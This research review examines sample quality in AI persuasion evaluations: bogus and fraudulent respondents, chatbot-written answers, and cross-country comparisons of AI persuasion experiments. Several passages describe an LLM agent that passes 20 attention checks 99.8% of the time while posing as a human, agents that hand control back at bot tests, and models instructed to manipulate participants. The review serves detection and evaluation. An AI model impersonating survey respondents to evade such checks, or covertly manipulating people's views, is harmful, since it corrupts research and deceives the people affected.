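Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* reports a test of which kind of sample is closer to the public. In June and July 2021, Pew surveyed 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three volunteer sources and three probability panels that had recruited by post. It weighted all six samples in the same way and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records, such as how many people smoke, receive food stamps or have children.

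The volunteer samples differed from the benchmarks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the probability panels by 2.6. On the 25 benchmarks available for subgroups, the volunteer samples' average error was 11.2 points for adults under 30 and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. The probability panels' error was 3.6 points for each group.

A shortage of young or Hispanic volunteers would not explain errors of this size. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* reports that 0.1% of American adults received at least three of four government benefits (food stamps, Social Security, unemployment compensation and workers' compensation) in the past year. Between 6% and 9% of the volunteer samples reported receiving at least three, as did between 15% and 18% of the volunteers who gave an age under 30. Also, 8% of volunteers answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated yes/no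 questions, compared with 1% of probability panel members.

Pew calls these people bogus respondents. They make little effort to answer truthfully, and they probably say "yes" because a "no" might disqualify them from a paid survey. Many presumably also lie about their age and ethnicity. The drop-down menu for year of birth began with recent years, so a careless respondent could more easily select a birth year that made them 20 than one that made them 70. Among volunteers who gave an age of 65 or over, hardly anyone said "yes" to everything, and the average error was only 2.6 points.

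Weighting cannot repair this, because giving young people more weight would also give more weight to the bogus respondents who claim to be young.

False answers distort estimates of rare beliefs and behaviours the most. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes a volunteer-panel poll in which a substantial share of young Americans appeared to agree with antisemitic statements, including Holocaust denial. When Pew asked its own probability panel in 2024, very few young people denied the Holocaust. Safety researchers often want to measure something rare. If 1% of users have stopped taking a medicine because a chatbot told them to, and 8% of respondents answer "yes" to everything, a survey would put the rate at almost 9%.

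Probability panels over-represent voters, because people who vote are also more willing to join a panel. All three in Pew's test overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points. The volunteer samples were more accurate on turnout, and two came within a point of the true figure. Pew Research Center found the same over-representation of civically engaged people in a 2016 study. An evaluation of political persuasion on a probability panel would therefore include too many engaged citizens, who may hold firmer views and be harder to persuade.

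In *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic*, Enns and Marshall (2026) argue that readers can no longer judge a survey's accuracy by whether its sample was randomly selected. They work for Verasight, a firm that sells both kinds of sample. Their criticism of the "probability-based" label is reasonable, since most people invited to join a panel ignore the invitation. But in Pew's test, the three probability panels had average errors between 2.3 and 3.0 points, while the best volunteer sample had an average error of 5.0. Pew masked the companies' names, and its volunteer sources were commercial panels and marketplaces, so these errors may not apply to Prolific.

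### Attention and honesty on different platforms

Volunteer sources differ a great deal from one another. In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) wrote or adapted 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk", and asked participants how far they agreed with each statement. Anyone who agrees with one statement in a pair should disagree with the other, so the two answers should be negatively correlated. The correlation was significantly negative for 21 of the 27 pairs among 100 people on CloudResearch's Connect, and for 23 pairs among 100 people on Prolific. Among 400 people on MTurk, 26 pairs had significant positive correlations, apparently because participants gave similar answers to one statement after another without reading them.

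Researchers often try to exclude careless workers by requiring a high approval rate. Kay recruited another 600 MTurk workers with more than 500 completed tasks and approval above 95%, and again found positive correlations for 26 pairs. He then removed everyone who had answered too fast, given the same response to more than half of the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This excluded 61% of the second sample, but seven pairs still had significant positive correlations. Approval rates probably fail as a filter because clients approve careless work too.

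*Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* (2026) is the widest comparison so far, with 13,053 participants. In it, samples with demographic quotas resembled the population more closely, in attitudes as well as in age or ethnicity, but their members often paid less attention and made less effort. Two attention checks near the start of a questionnaire improved the quality of the answers without making the sample less representative.

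The samples from Prolific and Connect were among the most attentive. Lucid, a marketplace that pools members of many panels, was among the closest to the population but also among the least attentive. MTurk without filters did badly on almost everything. Phone use may explain part of the trade-off between attentiveness and representativeness. About 70% of participants from Lucid and from Forthright, both quota-based sources, answered on a mobile device, compared with under 10% elsewhere. People on phones may be more distracted, but a platform with few of them misses a large part of the public.

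All nine groups also took part in a well-known experiment in which people react differently to spending on "welfare" and spending on "the poor". *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* reports that the average effect appeared in every sample, and that weighting recovered it even on MTurk. Differences in the effect by party, ethnicity and age appeared only in the more representative samples, and weighting did not bring them out in the others. Evaluators who look for such differences in a skewed platform sample may therefore miss them, even if the sample gives the right average.

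Commercial panels do not necessarily supply more careful participants than crowdsourcing platforms. In *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023), people on Prolific and CloudResearch passed more attention checks and remembered more of what they had read than people from MTurk, the survey company Qualtrics or an undergraduate pool. Kay cites that study's calculation that a good answer cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk, because researchers there pay for so many useless ones.

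Readers should check who paid for such rankings. OConnel et al. (2025) note that Prolific funded two studies that ranked it above its rivals, and that CloudResearch then sponsored a reply that reached the opposite conclusion. Kay, whose university funded his work, also found Prolific far ahead of MTurk, so that finding does not depend on sponsors.

Participants also differ in how many studies they have already done. Researchers examined browsing histories that American survey takers donated in 2018 and 2019. By the most cautious of four definitions, about 35% of respondents from Lucid were professional survey takers, compared with 8% from YouGov and 2% of those recruited through Facebook advertisements. The professionals rushed more, but their answers were no less stable over time. More worryingly, 72% of the Lucid respondents had tried to take at least one questionnaire more than once. Experience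 is a particular problem for AI evaluations because someone who has already talked to several persuasive chatbots, and read the explanation at the end of each study, may recognise the next one.

### Are participants people, answering for themselves?

Some participants are not where they claim to be. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a series of studies that Jaffe, Litman and colleagues published in 2026. They showed MTurk workers with a record of poor answers pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an aubergine, which is an "eggplant" in the United States and a "brinjal" in India. Of these workers, 96% chose the Indian name. In video interviews, suspicious participants turned out to be people who spoke little English. The researchers also found Facebook posts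 offering MTurk accounts for sale.

This may explain an odd result in Kay's data. He asked his supposedly American MTurk participants whether they were a large language model, and 37% of the first sample said yes. Another 27% answered "English", as if he had asked which language they spoke.

Other participants are real people who live where they say they do, but they have a chatbot write their answers. Janet Xu and two colleagues began studying this after one researcher noticed survey answers that were unusually long, free of typos and polite, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Nearly a third of the roughly 800 Prolific members they surveyed said they had used AI to answer survey questions at least some of the time. That figure depends on people admitting it, and it counts anyone who has ever done so.

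*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* instead relies on the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants, recorded in three studies between May and July 2025. The researchers flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of the answer, then checked each case by hand. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed, despite measures to deter them. These people were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which suggests some were working through a proxy or running several accounts. The method would miss anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a second screen and typed it out.

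Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) report a worse experience in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. In their pilot study on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Copying is weaker evidence of LLM use than a keystroke record, but some of the answers were plainly machine-written. For the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, added tests for bots and hid an instruction in white text that only software would read. Only 4.7% of participants then tried to copy or paste, and 1.6% included the hidden keyword, "hazelnut". A few participants passed every test but submitted identical nonsense.

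The most serious possibility is that no person takes part. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that completes surveys without a human. It gives a language model an invented person's age, schooling, income and politics, keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent, and types each response letter by letter with plausible mistakes. Westwood ran it 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, and it made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It usually declined tasks that would have given it away, such as writing computer code in FORTRAN or reciting the US Constitution. It also guessed the purpose of a political science experiment in most trials. Westwood used o4-mini, which newer models have since overtaken.

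Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood tested the program on his own survey. They argue that to damage real research, an agent would have to open an account on a platform, pass its identity checks, build up a credible history and avoid the patterns the platform watches for. They say this is harder than using a chatbot to help with answers or giving an agent the link to one survey. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his results. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply.

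The distinction between what an agent can do and how often it does it is sound, but the obstacles may be lower than described in the reply. A member who has passed every identity check can still hand a survey to an agent, and anyone who buys an account also gets its history. Rilla and colleagues note that some agents return control to their owner when they meet a test for bots.

It has proved difficult to measure how often AI agents answer online studies. One research team suspected from response times that bots had entered its Prolific data, but accepts in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that a critic showed this evidence to be insufficient. Two larger studies tried to measure the problem in 2026. Gordon and colleagues, in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, ran an automatic check on 5,200 respondents from ten platforms.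 Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave participants on seven platforms a set of tests that distinguish people from agents.

| | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Members who say they have used AI for survey answers | Nearly a third on Prolific |
| Keystroke study | Text that the participant could not have typed | 9% on Prolific |
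| Zhang and colleagues | Participants who failed tests for AI | 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch, 40% on MTurk |
| Gordon and colleagues | Responses that an automatic check attributed to software | 11–16% on MTurk, 1% or less elsewhere |

Zhang and colleagues also tested people in person, and 2.4% failed. If every agent fails the tests and people at home fail as often as people in a laboratory, the 6% failure rate on Prolific implies that about 3.7% of participants there were agents. People at home are probably more distracted, which would make the true share smaller.

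Gordon and colleagues' estimate for Prolific is lower still, but the study has a conflict of interest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific funded the work, employs two of its authors, including Gordon, and built the detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood, who declined an invitation to collaborate, objects that outsiders cannot test it. The responses the detector flagged on MTurk were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. The flagged responses therefore look like the work of older, cruder bots. The detector may be missing better agents, or there may have been few to find.

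Present evidence suggests that, on the platforms safety researchers mostly use, people who answer carelessly or misrepresent themselves are a bigger problem than autonomous agents. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had several times the effect of agents or AI assistance. That could change quickly, since agents are improving and the number of careless people is not growing. Probability panels have some protection from agents because people can join only by invitation, though invited members can still ask a chatbot for help. Westwood thinks samples drawn from addresses are probably immune to agents, and Pew Research Center takes the same view of its own panel.

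### What contamination does to a treatment effect

For an experiment, the damage depends on how the unwanted participants respond to the treatment. If they make up a share c of the sample,

observed effect = (1 − c) × effect on genuine participants + c × effect on the others

People who answer without reading do not respond to the treatment, so they lower the average effect. If a chatbot moves attentive people by 6 points and a fifth of the sample is not paying attention, the measured effect will be 4.8 points. In a safety evaluation, this underestimate makes a dangerous model look safer.

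Dilution also makes an effect harder to detect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so a 9% smaller effect requires about 21% more people. The keystroke study estimated from simulations that undetected cheating at the level it found could cut effects by 10% and require samples up to 30% larger, presumably because cheating also adds noise.

Random assignment gives some protection against careless respondents because it puts similar numbers of them in the treatment and control groups. They can shrink an effect but cannot systematically create or reverse one. Random assignment does not protect correlations between answers, as Kay's contradictory statements show, or comparisons between subgroups. If bogus respondents disproportionately claim to be under 30, an evaluator checking whether young people are vulnerable to a manipulative chatbot may find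 little effect because many of the supposed young people never read what it wrote.

AI assistance distorts tests of performance differently. Participants flagged in the keystroke study outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of both groups in an experiment cheat to that extent, each group's average rises by about 0.14 standard deviations, and the difference between the groups may stay the same. But if the experiment measures how much AI improves performance, control participants who secretly use a chatbot are receiving the treatment. If a quarter of the control group does this with a model as good as the one under test, the measured benefit will be a quarter too small.

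Autonomous agents can make a measured effect too small or too large. An agent that ignores the treatment dilutes the effect, as a careless person would. An agent that infers what the researcher hopes to find, as Westwood's program often could, may give answers that support it. Suppose that a chatbot has no effect on people, but agents in the treatment group report opinions 20 points closer to the chatbot's position. If agents make up 5% of the sample, the experiment will show an effect of 1 point. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an experiment with 20,000 participants has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so this false effect would look highly significant.

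The consequences of location fraud are harder to predict. A person in another country who poses as an American may not follow the chatbot's English and so may not respond to it, or may have no firm opinion on American policy and so change his answer easily. Such people would also blur any real difference in a comparison between countries. Someone with several accounts could end up in both the treatment and the control group, and counting that person as several independent participants makes the margin of error too small.

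Even honest participants may behave differently once they expect to encounter machines, an effect Rilla and colleagues call spillover. For example, in an experiment comparing persuasion by a chatbot with persuasion by a person, participants who assume every partner is a chatbot may treat the two alike, which would shrink the measured difference.

Screening can remove some of these people, but removing inattentive participants after the conversation can bias the comparison between groups, just as dropout can. Evaluators can avoid this bias by checking attention before they assign anyone to a group. A conventional check would still let through an agent like Westwood's, so they would also need to record how participants type.

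## Does AI persuade people more in some countries than in others?

An evaluator has to decide whether an effect measured in one country would appear in another. To investigate this, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 crowdworkers: 3,590 in the United Kingdom, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. They concluded that results from one region may not generalise to others. People in the three countries clearly behaved differently, but the published analysis never compares the AI's effects between countries, so whether the AI affected them differently remains open.

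### The DeepMind experiments

The researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025. Each experiment covered one country and one of three domains: public policy, finance or health. Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated a proposal, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment. In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they picked a problem (sleep, digestion or inflammation) and said whether they preferred a stronger supplement or one with fewer side effects, both of them invented.

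The researchers then randomly divided participants into three groups of about equal size. A control group turned over flip cards with short arguments, all favouring one side. The other two groups had at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. For one group, the instructions also prohibited deceiving participants or inventing information. For the other, they required manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

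Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and faced two choices that seemed to have real consequences. One cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser. In the other, they could donate a bonus payment to a campaign group, invest it in the strategy they had chosen or exchange it for a trial of the supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

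The researchers counted changes of opinion differently depending on where people started. Participants who had opposed the side they were pushed towards "changed sides" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. Those who were neutral or already leaned that way "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below combine the three countries.

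| | Flip cards | AI told not to deceive | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
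| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these effects as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of people who show it divided by the share who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. In finance, the odds of changing sides were 0.54 with flip cards and 1.87 with the manipulative AI, a ratio of 3.44.

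Both versions of the AI beat the flip cards on three of the four finance outcomes and three of the four policy outcomes. The exceptions were asking for a financial adviser and donating to a campaign group, where the differences could be due to chance. In health, the manipulative version made more people change sides than the cards did, but the version told not to deceive strengthened fewer people's views than the cards. Telling Gemini to manipulate raised the share of its replies that contained a manipulative tactic in the policy experiments from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not significantly change any policy outcome.

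All of these effects are measured against one-sided cards that people read, so they understate how far the AI moved people compared with no persuasion. They also depend on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards, written as comments from a focus group, strengthened the views of 58% of the people who read them, compared with 17% for the finance cards. A weak result for the AI in health may therefore be partly due to strong cards. Differences between countries could also be partly due to the cards, because the researchers wrote separate policy and finance cards for India.

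### What the country tests compare

The researchers tested whether each of the four outcomes in each domain was equally common in the three countries, and found a difference in all 12 tests. When they compared the countries in pairs, India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The British and American samples differed in only five of the 12 comparisons in the published table, but those five included all three decisions about money.

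These tests pooled the groups within each country, including the people who had only read flip cards. They therefore compare levels, not treatment effects. Invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a third of participants in each country read flip cards and two thirds talk to the AI:

| | Flip cards | AI | All participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 20% | 33% | 29% | 2 |
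| Country B | 40% | 57% | 51% | 2 |

The AI doubles the odds of the outcome in both countries. But a test on all participants would compare 29% with 51%, and with a thousand people in each country, the difference between the countries would be highly significant. It would be significant even if the AI had no effect in either country, because people in Country B are more likely to show the outcome without the AI.

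The pooled test can also miss a real difference. If the AI raised an outcome from 30% to 45% in one country and left it at 40% in another, the pooled rate would be 40% in both.

A model that separates the two questions would be

log odds of the outcome = a + b × AI + c × India + d × (AI × India)

Here "AI" is 1 for people who talked to the AI and 0 for people who read the cards, and "India" is 1 for Indian participants and 0 for, say, British ones. c measures how much more common the outcome is in India without the AI. d, which statisticians call an interaction, measures how much the AI's effect differs between the countries. A significant pooled difference can come from c alone, so finding out whether a British result applies in India requires d.

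Even an estimate of d depends on the scale. In the table above, the odds ratios are identical, so d is zero. Yet the AI adds 13 percentage points in Country A and 17 in Country B, so more people per thousand change their behaviour in Country B. Relative to the starting rate, the increase is larger in Country A (about two thirds) than in Country B (43%). A regulator concerned with the number of people harmed should probably use percentage points.

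The pattern in India looks at least partly like a baseline difference in how participants respond, whether or not they talk to an AI. In both policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than the others to strengthen their views but more likely to sign up for something or give up part of their bonus. If the AI were more persuasive in India, one would expect both attitude change and action to be higher there. A general willingness to go along with requests, or a habit of avoiding the ends of a rating scale, could produce this pattern even among people who never spoke to the AI. The published results cannot show whether either did.

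### Other differences between the three samples

The experiments also covered different issues. Indians considered farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and the legal status of gig workers. Americans considered public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes) and police use of facial recognition. The British experiment also included facial recognition, along with high-speed rail and tax on private schools. People may have firm opinions on some of these subjects and none on others.

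The funds offered to Indian investors had different names and likely returns from those offered elsewhere. The steady fund might gain 12% or lose 5% in India, but gain 8% or lose 2% elsewhere. In the policy experiments, participants could donate a bonus of $3 in the United States, £3 in Britain or ₹180 in India. At recent exchange rates, £3 is worth about $4 and ₹180 about $2, so a British participant who donated everything gave up about twice as much as an Indian one. However, ₹180 buys more in India than $2 does in the United States.

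Recruitment is another possible explanation. Akbulut and colleagues recruited through crowd-working platforms and thank separate teams for collecting the data in India and in the other two countries. If the platforms also differed, the comparison between countries is also a comparison between platforms, and participants on different platforms can give quite different answers even within the United States.

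The health experiments allow the cleanest comparison because the published supplements and reviews are the same for all three countries. India differed significantly from both other countries on all four health outcomes, so the choice of policies and funds cannot explain all the differences between countries. But this comparison also uses pooled rates, and the difference may come from the people recruited or the value of the bonus.

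Nobody can yet calculate the AI's effect in each country from the published figures, because the paper breaks outcomes down by experimental group and by country, but not by both at once. The researchers say they aim to release the data, which would allow a proper test, though not a very sensitive one. Only about 45% of participants in the policy experiments started on the opposing side, which leaves roughly 460 Indian participants who could have changed sides, spread over three groups. By a rough calculation, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between India and the United Kingdom in the AI's effect on changing sides only if the odds ratio for that effect in one country were more than twice that in the other. Combining several outcomes and domains would make the test more sensitive.

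The country tests are useful for estimating how common a behavior is in each country. For example, the British figure is not a reliable guide to the share of Indians who would spend money on a supplement after a conversation like this. The tests give much weaker support to the paper's stronger recommendation, that developers must test manipulation in each region where they deploy a system. One Indian sample also cannot represent "non-Western" populations in general.

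### Three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate effect for each country studied. The experiments took place before the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100, discussed the election with an AI that supported one of them, and then rated their preference again. The American conversations had three rounds, and the Canadian and Polish experiments followed a similar procedure.

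The researchers compared people whose AI supported one candidate with people whose AI supported the other. The effect is therefore the difference between two groups pushed in opposite directions, and each AI may have moved people by only about half that amount.

| | Participants | Effect (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
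| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |

The effects in the table are for the standard version of the AI, which 766 Canadians and 523 Poles used; the other participants in those two countries talked to restricted versions. The gap between the United States and Canada is about five times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect on voting intentions was also smallest in the United States. Compared with an AI that supported the opponent, an AI that supported a candidate raised the share of people intending to vote for that candidate by two or three percentage points in the United States, eight to ten in Canada and six to nine in the first round in Poland.

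An evaluator who had tested only Americans would have underestimated the effect in Canada and Poland by a factor of more than three. This is the strongest evidence that the choice of country can change the result of a persuasion test. Canadians and Poles may not be more persuadable than Americans, though, since nearly everything about the elections also differed.

The country comparison may not have been part of the original plan. A referee's summary of the manuscript, in the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, mentions only the American election and a Massachusetts ballot measure, which suggests that the researchers added Canada and Poland later.

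### Why the American effect was smaller

Part of the gap between countries comes from what participants discussed. Half of the Americans discussed a personal quality of the candidates, such as integrity, and half discussed a policy. The published regression implies an effect of about 2 points for personal qualities and about 4 for policies. Canadians and Poles always discussed policies, so the fairest comparison is between the 4 points for Americans who discussed policies and the 10 points for Canadians and Poles.

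Much of the rest probably comes from how settled people's opinions were. Donald Trump was running for president for the third time, and most American voters had long since made up their minds about him. Mark Carney had become leader of Canada's Liberal Party only weeks before the election, and Karol Nawrocki, one of the two leading candidates in Poland, had never held elected office. The data fit this explanation. Two Americans whose initial ratings were one standard deviation apart gave final ratings about 41 points apart, compared with 33 points for Canadians and 32 for Poles. The Americans therefore started further apart, kept more of their initial differences, or both. Initial ratings and the experimental conditions together accounted for 94% of the variation in Americans' final ratings, but 79% in the other two countries.

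The Massachusetts experiment supports this interpretation, because in it Americans discussed a less familiar subject, a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those whose AI argued for the proposal ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those whose AI argued against it, an effect almost eight times as large as in the presidential experiment. Excluding people with extreme views enlarges the figure, since the remaining participants had more room to move. But an AI that argued for the proposal also made strong opponents 14.8 points more favourable than a control AI did. Americans were clearly not hard to persuade in general, so a model's persuasiveness on one subject may be a poor guide to its persuasiveness on another, even in the same country.

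The model's instructions mattered about as much as the country. When Lin and colleagues told the AI to avoid facts and evidence, its effect fell from 10.0 to about 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. The restricted AI had a slightly smaller effect in Poland than the ordinary one had in the United States. A developer who used different prompts in two countries could easily mistake the effect of the prompt for a national difference.

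The choice of model is a less convincing explanation. In Canada, the effects were 11.0 points for a GPT model, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for Llama, and these differences were not significant. But with only about 250 people per model, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. The Canadian and Polish experiments also took place months after the American one, when participants may have had more experience with chatbots.

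Recruitment could also contribute. In an exploratory analysis, trust in AI was the most important moderator in Canada, where people who trusted AI more changed their preferences more. In Poland, the most important moderator was age, and the effects were smaller for older people. If one country's sample contained more young people or more people who trust AI, its average effect would be larger even if similar people in all three countries responded alike. Researchers could check this by reweighting the samples to the same mix of traits, provided that trust in AI means the same thing to people in each country.

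Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But the paper's supplement describes telling American participants that the study was about how humans and AI interact and that the AI was neutral. The researchers revealed the AI's instructions only afterwards. The American result is therefore closer to covert persuasion than to an open debate.

### Large experiments in one country

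The biggest experiments on AI persuasion, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, took place only in the United Kingdom, so they do not compare countries. Some of the same researchers later compared AI with expert human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They again recruited on Prolific, accepted only adults fluent in English and, in the three experiments on opinions, used ten British policy issues.

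Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. Compared with a control group that discussed a neutral subject with a chatbot, AI moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale. Ordinary Prolific members moved them by 4.7 points, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and elite debaters by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After more coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they reached 9.7 points.

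These effects are larger than those in any of the three elections Lin and colleagues studied, but they do not show that British people are easier to persuade. The British conversations were about policies rather than candidates, lasted a median of 14 minutes, mostly used newer models and were compared with a neutral control group, so the two sets of figures do not measure the same thing. The same problem affects most attempts to compare countries by collecting studies from each.

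Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence on why the AI won is more useful for thinking about other countries. The AI wrote replies averaging 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to a similar length and speed, its conversations contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of these claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* notes that the British *Levers* study and Lin and colleagues also traced persuasion to the accumulation of factual claims.

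Several conditions that differ between countries could change how much AI persuades people. People who already know a subject well have less to learn about it, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders shrank from 7.0 points to 5.4 as people's prior knowledge of the issue increased. People who read slowly in the language of the conversation may take in less of a 294-word reply. A model may also have more information about American politics than about politics in a smaller country. In a commentary on Lin and colleagues' paper, quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit such "imbalances in what the models 'know'". A model with few facts about a country might persuade people there less, or it might make up more claims, which could be almost as persuasive.

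Researchers could test these mechanisms within one country. They could brief half the participants on the subject first, or compare native speakers with people using a second language. If the effect differed between the groups, researchers could roughly predict its size in another country by surveying knowledge or reading ability there.

Hackenburg and colleagues also examined 14 participant traits, divided into 49 categories. The AI's lead over human persuaders was significant in 45 of them and ranged from 3.3 to 9.0 points. This supports the claim that AI persuades better than people, but it is weaker evidence about how dangerous the AI is. Suppose the AI moves opinions by 14 points and human persuaders by 8 in one group, while the figures are 9 and 3 in another. The lead is 6 points in both, but the AI has a much larger effect in the first. The researchers caution that all their participants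 had chosen to take part, many of them in several sessions, and that people who would avoid such conversations may respond differently.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity in Britain for seven years. It is unknown whether AI would have a similar lead with another cause, or where people give mainly through a temple or a mosque.

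Most of the effects faded within five to ten months of the conversations. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments gave new ratings. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If effects faded at the same rate everywhere, a 7-point gap between two countries would shrink to about 1 point. Persuasion could equally last longer where people hear fewer opposing arguments afterwards, but a country comparison that stops at the end of the conversation could not detect that difference.

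### Variation without a change of country

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared AI with human persuaders. It found almost no difference on average, though the more recent contest with experts has superseded that result. Results varied considerably between the studies, even though all seven recruited from Prolific, Lucid or MTurk and most participants were American.

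Despite this, the results varied widely. The researchers estimated that 76% of the variation between the 12 effects reflected real differences rather than chance. The model, the type of conversation and the subject together appeared to explain most of these differences. However, the analysis used five coefficients to represent these three factors and had only 12 effects to estimate them from, so it could have fit well by accident. Hölbling and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply outside WEIRD populations. But if results vary this much between American studies, a difference between one American study and one Kenyan study would be weak evidence that Americans and Kenyans differ.

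Experiments without AI have covered many more countries. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The effects were small and depended on people's initial beliefs about climate change and on the outcome measured. The best intervention for beliefs strengthened them by 2.3%, and the best for information sharing increased it by 12.1%, but none persuaded people to put more effort into a task that funded tree planting. Because the effects depended on initial beliefs, and some countries have more sceptics than others, the average effect should differ between countries even if sceptics everywhere respond alike.

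Porter and Wood (2021) found more consistent results in *The global effectiveness of fact-checking*. They tested 22 fact-checks at the same time in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. On average, the fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later. Like AI persuasion, fact-checks give people factual claims about a specific subject. The results therefore support a modest expectation that an AI that persuades people in one country will also persuade people in another, though the size of the effect remains uncertain.

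Lin and colleagues' results fit that expectation. The AI moved preferences in the intended direction in all three countries, but the size of the effect varied by a factor of three. A regulator who relied on the American experiment would have been right that the model could persuade voters in Canada and Poland, but wrong about whether its effect there exceeded an alarm threshold of 5 points.

### How to test for a difference between countries

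A convincing comparison would use the same model, instructions and type of recruitment in every country, with a control group in each. Choosing the subject is harder, because the same subject can be familiar in one country and obscure in another, but using a different subject in each country makes the effects hard to compare. Researchers could include several subjects in every country, some shared and some local, and measure how much participants already knew about each. They could then see whether differences between countries are larger than differences between subjects. DeepMind's British and American policy experiments already shared one subject, facial recognition, so their data could provide a small test of this kind.

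Such comparisons also need large samples. If participants divide equally between an AI group and a control group, the number needed in each of two countries for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in effects is approximately

n = 2 × (5.6 × σ / δ)²

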